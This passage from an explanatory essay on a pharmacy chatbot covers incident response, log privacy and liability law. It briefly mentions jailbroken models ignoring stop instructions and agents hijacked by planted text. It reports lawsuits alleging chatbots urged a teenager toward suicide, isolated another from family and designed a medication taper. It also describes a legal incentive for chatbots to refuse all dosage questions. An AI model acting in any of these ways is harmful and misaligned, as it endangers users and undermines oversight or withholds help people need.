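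| Notification rules | Who contacts customers and authorities, and how soon | Complete a draft notice |

The off switches have to be built in ordinary code that rejects the tool's calls, because a jailbroken model might not follow an instruction to stop. The people on call also need authority to use the switches without asking for approval. Closing the dosage feature for an hour by mistake sends about three extra customers to a pharmacist, which does far less harm than leaving a wrong dose on display while someone looks for a manager.

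The pharmacy should adapt parts of the provider's reporting process. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days, which is far too slow for a parent who has just read a wrong dose. *OpenAI launches safety bug bounty for AI abuse risks* (Tarre, 2026) describes a newer programme for safety problems that may not qualify as security flaws. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* notes that when planted text hijacks an agent, testers must be able to reproduce the hijacking at least half the time. This rule excludes one-off results, but the pharmacy has to investigate a wrong dose even if it can never reproduce the error.

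Restoring only part of an old version can cause a new fault, since instructions written for one model may work badly with another. The provider may also retire the old model, so the pharmacy should keep a tested replacement model or plan to run without the chatbot until it has one.

### A Saturday at the pharmacy

The pharmacy sells children's paracetamol syrup in two strengths. At 9:10 one Saturday, a father presses the report button because the amount on his screen doesn't match the label on the bottle. The on-call pharmacist's phone rings, and she opens the log. She sees that the chatbot showed him the passage for the weaker syrup, although he has the stronger one. A parent who followed it would give about twice the intended dose.

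At 9:18 she switches off dosage answers without waiting to learn the cause. Order lookups continue, and anyone who asks about a dose sees the pharmacists' telephone number and the emergency number. The engineer searches the logs and finds 23 customers who received the wrong passage, the first on Thursday evening. Three pharmacists start phoning, beginning with the families of the youngest children. By 10:10 they have reached 17 customers. One child has had four double doses, and the pharmacist sends the family straight to hospital. The other six get a text message while staff keep phoning them.

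Later that day, the engineer traces the fault to Thursday's update of the product list, which swapped the strengths of the two syrups. The automatic checks had missed the error because the displayed text matched its source. Asking parents to confirm the product name hadn't helped because the name was correct. No alert went off because refunds and blocked messages looked normal. The engineer restores Wednesday's list but keeps dosage answers off because other entries may also be wrong. The team copies the relevant logs so that the 90-day rule doesn't delete them. The chief pharmacist sends the authorities any report the law requires. The child recovers, and every affected family receives a written explanation.

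OpenAI's incident plan has teams establish the root cause, scope and impact, then make longer-term repairs. The pharmacy does this during the following week. Its safety case called for repeating the checks after edits to leaflets but not after changes to the product list, so Thursday's update went live untested. This made the safety case's premise about correct strengths fail, which the team had trusted because two pharmacists had checked every passage. Staff recheck the whole list, add the two syrups to the regression tests, and require every change to product data to pass the release gate. They restore dosage answers to 5% of customers first. The written account of the incident records decisions without blaming individuals, because staff who fear punishment report problems late.

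### Monitoring and privacy

The pharmacists could phone 23 families only because the logs linked each conversation to an account. Anonymous logs would have shown the error but not which children were at risk. However, a thief or a curious employee could use the same records to find out who has asked about contraception, depression or an overdose.

The pharmacy can separate these uses by storing conversations under random numbers and separately storing the list that links those numbers to accounts. Only the people on call can open that list, and the system records every time they do. This makes casual browsing much harder, though the conversations still aren't anonymous, since customers often write their own names in them.

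A drawback of the 90-day limit is that if a fault came to light on day 100, the pharmacy would no longer have the earliest conversations and would have to warn everyone who had bought the syrup. It could find those customers in its order records, so keeping the text of every conversation for years would mostly save some unnecessary phone calls, which is a weak reason to store so much medical information. The provider may keep its own copies for monitoring, and the pharmacy should check for how long before it promises customers that their messages will be deleted.

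### Commercial pressure and the cost of delay

A manager can calculate exactly what a delay costs but can only estimate how likely it is to prevent harm. Suppose the chatbot would save the pharmacy £400 a day in staff time, so that a month's delay costs about £12,000. If the extra month of testing lowers the risk from one poisoning every 20 years to one every 100 years, it prevents 0.2 poisonings over five years. The pharmacy would pay £60,000 per poisoning prevented, which is easy to justify when the victim would probably be a child. A month's delay to make the answers about opening hours more accurate would be hard to justify.

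Delay can also hurt customers, because a parent who gets no answer at night may guess the dose. Releasing features separately reduces the harm from delay. The pharmacy can launch order lookups and answers about opening hours on the planned date and hold back dosage answers until their safety case is ready, much as OpenAI released Astra while restricting its advanced cyber functions.

The GPT-4o update was an easier case than either of these. Users already had a working version, so another week of testing would have done them little harm. But a launch date creates pressure even when nobody outside the company is waiting. The pharmacy should therefore ensure that nobody who can refuse a launch earns a bonus for meeting the date.

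## Legal duties and liability for foreseeable harm

The family whose child swallowed four double doses of paracetamol could sue the pharmacy, even though the child recovered. Their chances would depend largely on whether the pharmacy should have foreseen the mistake, but the role of foreseeability varies with the kind of claim. Suppose the British pharmacy also sells to customers in Ireland, so that EU law covers its chatbot too.

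### Negligence and the swapped syrups

In a negligence claim, the family has to show that the pharmacy owed the child reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the injury. The pharmacy is liable only for the kind of harm that a reasonable company in its position would have foreseen, but it need not have foreseen how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the vapour exploded, and he was severely burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were an obvious danger of the lamps, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

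By that standard, the pharmacy should have foreseen a wrong dose, even if it did not predict a faulty update to the product list. It sold the syrup in two strengths, and its safety case depended on every passage stating the right strength.

The family also has to show that the pharmacy left out a precaution worth taking. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. To use invented figures, suppose a pharmacist could check changes to the product list in an hour a week at £40 an hour, making B £2,080 a year. If swapped strengths would otherwise seriously injure a child once in 20 years, at a loss of £500,000, P × L is £25,000 a year. If the check caught every error, it would prevent losses worth about twelve times its cost,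 and it would be worthwhile unless such injuries happened less than once in 240 years. English judges weigh the same considerations but don't usually multiply them.

### Whether a safer design was available

A US design-defect claim challenges the product rather than the company's conduct. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. California also lets claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

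The pharmacy's chatbot asked parents to confirm the syrup's name, which was correct. If it had asked them to type the strength printed on the bottle, the code could have detected the mismatch. The pharmacy might argue that another question would make tired parents give up, and a court would take that into account. But the strength question could have replaced the existing confirmation, and answering it would have taken parents a few seconds.

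Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, considering its reasonably foreseeable use. Claimants don't have to describe a better design or prove carelessness. In most cases, developers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would not help the pharmacy, because anyone could have discovered the swap by comparing the list with a bottle.

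The directive treats software as a product but excludes information, and that exclusion could matter more. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The pharmacy could argue that a wrong dose is also just bad information. The family has a better argument, because the passage was accurate and the software matched it to the wrong bottle. The case would be harder if a chatbot had written a false dose in its own words.

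### Misuse without bad intent

The amended EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition does not require the user to intend harm.

The parents in the syrup incident used the chatbot as intended, so there was no misuse. If their baby had been too young for the dosage table and the father had entered a higher age to get an answer, that would have been misuse in the Act's sense. The pharmacy could easily foresee a parent with a feverish baby doing this at 3 a.m., so it should test what happens when people enter false ages.

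The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess and reduce the risks of such misuse. A chatbot that only displays leaflets is unlikely to be high-risk, but software that calculates a dose for a particular patient may count as a medical device, and medical devices that need approval from an outside body are high-risk. The pharmacy's table of doses by weight is similar enough to such software to justify legal advice before launch.

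### Statutes in December 2026

The AI Act uses "provider" both for a company that trains a model and for one that offers a chatbot under its own name. The pharmacy is therefore the provider of its chatbot, although it rents the model. It is also a deployer, because it uses the chatbot in its business.

| Law | Who must comply | Needed before release | Penalty or remedy | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
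| EU AI Act, chatbots | Providers of systems that talk to people | A notice that users are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; machine-readable marks on generated content | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026; marks on older systems, 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment | The same | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
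| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; also adversarial testing and risk reduction for models with systemic risk | The same | 2 August 2025; fines, 2 August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | No set paperwork, but a product as safe as people are entitled to expect | Compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data | Products released after 9 December 2026 |
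| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A published protocol for suicidal users; a notice that the chatbot is AI where users could be misled; extra protection for known minors | Injured users can claim their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A transparency report; also a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
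| New York RAISE Act | Broadly the same large developers | A published safety framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |

AI Act fines are capped at the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. If the pharmacy had a turnover of €4 million, it would pay at most €120,000 for leaving out the notice. The amended Act also requires the pharmacy to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level.

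Providers of high-risk AI systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the deadline because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

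The amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this as the ninth prohibited practice. A provider that never intended such images still breaks the rule if they are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union gives refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, so an image generator without such measures may be illegal to release. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

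The EU's AI Office supervises chatbots whose provider also trained the model, such as ChatGPT. It can inspect a company's premises, demand access to a system and impose daily penalty payments until the company complies. National authorities supervise companies that build a chatbot on someone else's model, such as a pharmacy.

SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover the pharmacy's chatbot. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take measures against sexually explicit images.

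California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophes rather than smaller-scale harms such as wrong doses. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while New York will give them 72 hours. Neither state approves models before release. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed this provision. A White House proposal would override state AI laws altogether. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a database entry from July, lists the proposal as not yet enacted.

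### What courts have decided about chatbots

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that the company's chatbots drew him into sexual and emotionally dependent conversations, and that one urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what the chatbot did or whether it caused a user's death. Conway declined to hold, at that point, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle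 in January 2026, before any jury heard the case, so the question of causation remains open. The ruling is useful to later claimants, but it does not bind other courts.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises foreseeability more directly. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations. OpenAI denies causing his death and says that he broke its terms of use, that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times, and that any harm resulted partly from unforeseeable use.

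The case does not appear to have reached a verdict or a settlement. If the allegation about the flags is accurate, OpenAI will have difficulty calling the danger unforeseeable, because its software had detected it. The Raines would still have to prove that a reasonable response would have prevented the death.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI denies liability for the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she also disputes the company's free-speech defence. OpenAI's argument is stronger against a duty to warn than against a claim about design. Warning a particular victim would require knowledge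 about a particular user, but OpenAI could foresee that some user would eventually plan violence, which is a reason to build safeguards.

Two other cases are closer to the pharmacy's work. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive. They argue that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a pastor's allegation that inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. These are allegations, but they make similar harms easier for other developers to foresee. The pharmacy's rule that only pharmacists discuss prescription changes addresses the danger alleged in the epilepsy case.

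*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent accounts of what the company did wrong. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### The White House Accord

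On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: controls that monitor its models in training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees them all.

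The accord set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some in December. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before there are standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

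The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises part of its terms as "police yourselves". The promises could still have some legal effect because US consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices. If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls, a regulator could take action. The accord doesn't apply to the pharmacy or to most other companies that build chatbots on rented models.

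### Whether to write a duty of care into law

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that Congress should require chatbot companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. The advocacy group notes that companies can abandon voluntary promises, and cites a finding that they had kept only half of their 2023 safety commitments to the White House. The group also thinks such a law could have made OpenAI fix ChatGPT for Teens' unreliable crisis referrals before launch. This is plausible because outsiders found the problem with a list of prompts that OpenAI could have run itself.

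Lawsuits alone may also come too late to help. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Disney is opening the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. A family that wins damages from a bankrupt company may never receive them in full.

Opponents fear that a broad duty would make useful products too risky to offer. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom warned that the bill could amount to a total ban for minors. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the EU's AI Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and says the 2026 amendment mostly provided more time.

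Newsom's objection to AB 1064 was sound because testing can never show that a chatbot is incapable of a harmful reply. That objection applies much less to a duty of reasonable care, which a developer can meet even if its chatbot sometimes fails. But "reasonable" is vague, and a small company may not learn what it means until a jury decides. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by specifying the tests and letting a regulator update them.

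*AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) recommends EU food law as a model because the law defines what is safe and national authorities take samples to check. Belli objects that the AI Act and SB 53 mostly let companies choose their own tests. Food is easier to regulate this way because a laboratory can measure a contaminant in milk, while clinicians often disagree about what counts as a good reply to someone in distress. Fixed tests would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a chatbot shows a working crisis number.

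The worry that liability will make chatbots less useful is justified, because a company is more likely to be sued over a wrong answer than over a refusal. A parent can sue if a pharmacy's chatbot gives the wrong dose for a child, but probably won't if the chatbot refuses to answer and the parent guesses the dose. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the pharmacy to have its chatbot refuse every dosage question, even if more children were harmed as a result. A statute could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to measure and publish wrongful refusals as well as dangerous replies.

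### A published framework as evidence

A developer that follows its published safety framework can use its test records and decisions to show that it took reasonable care, but this is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Learned Hand's court still held the owner liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer whose framework only matches those of its rivals could be held liable for the same reason.

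If a developer ignores its own safety framework, claimants can use the document to show that the company knew of a danger and had already decided what to do about it. A court need not treat every internal rule as the legal standard, but a company will struggle to argue that a precaution was unreasonable after promising to take it. In California, SB 53 also lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework. The threat of a penalty makes companies' promises more credible, but it also gives them a reason to keep those promises vague.

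OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) covers severe risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, so it would be little help in a case about one teenager's conversations or one patient's medicine. The relevant evidence in such a case would be the crisis tests, the warnings the company received and what it did about them.

Keeping no records is risky. Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has a plausible case, and must presume the product defective if the company refuses. US federal courts don't accept a repair made after the harm as proof of negligence or a defect, so developers don't need to avoid repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. Claimants may still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible.

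The pharmacy should publish only promises that it can keep at full scale. While 5% of customers use the chatbot, the pharmacy could truthfully say on its website that a pharmacist reads every dosage conversation, because there are about four a day. After the full launch there would be about 77 a day, and if pharmacists began reading only a sample, that statement would become false.
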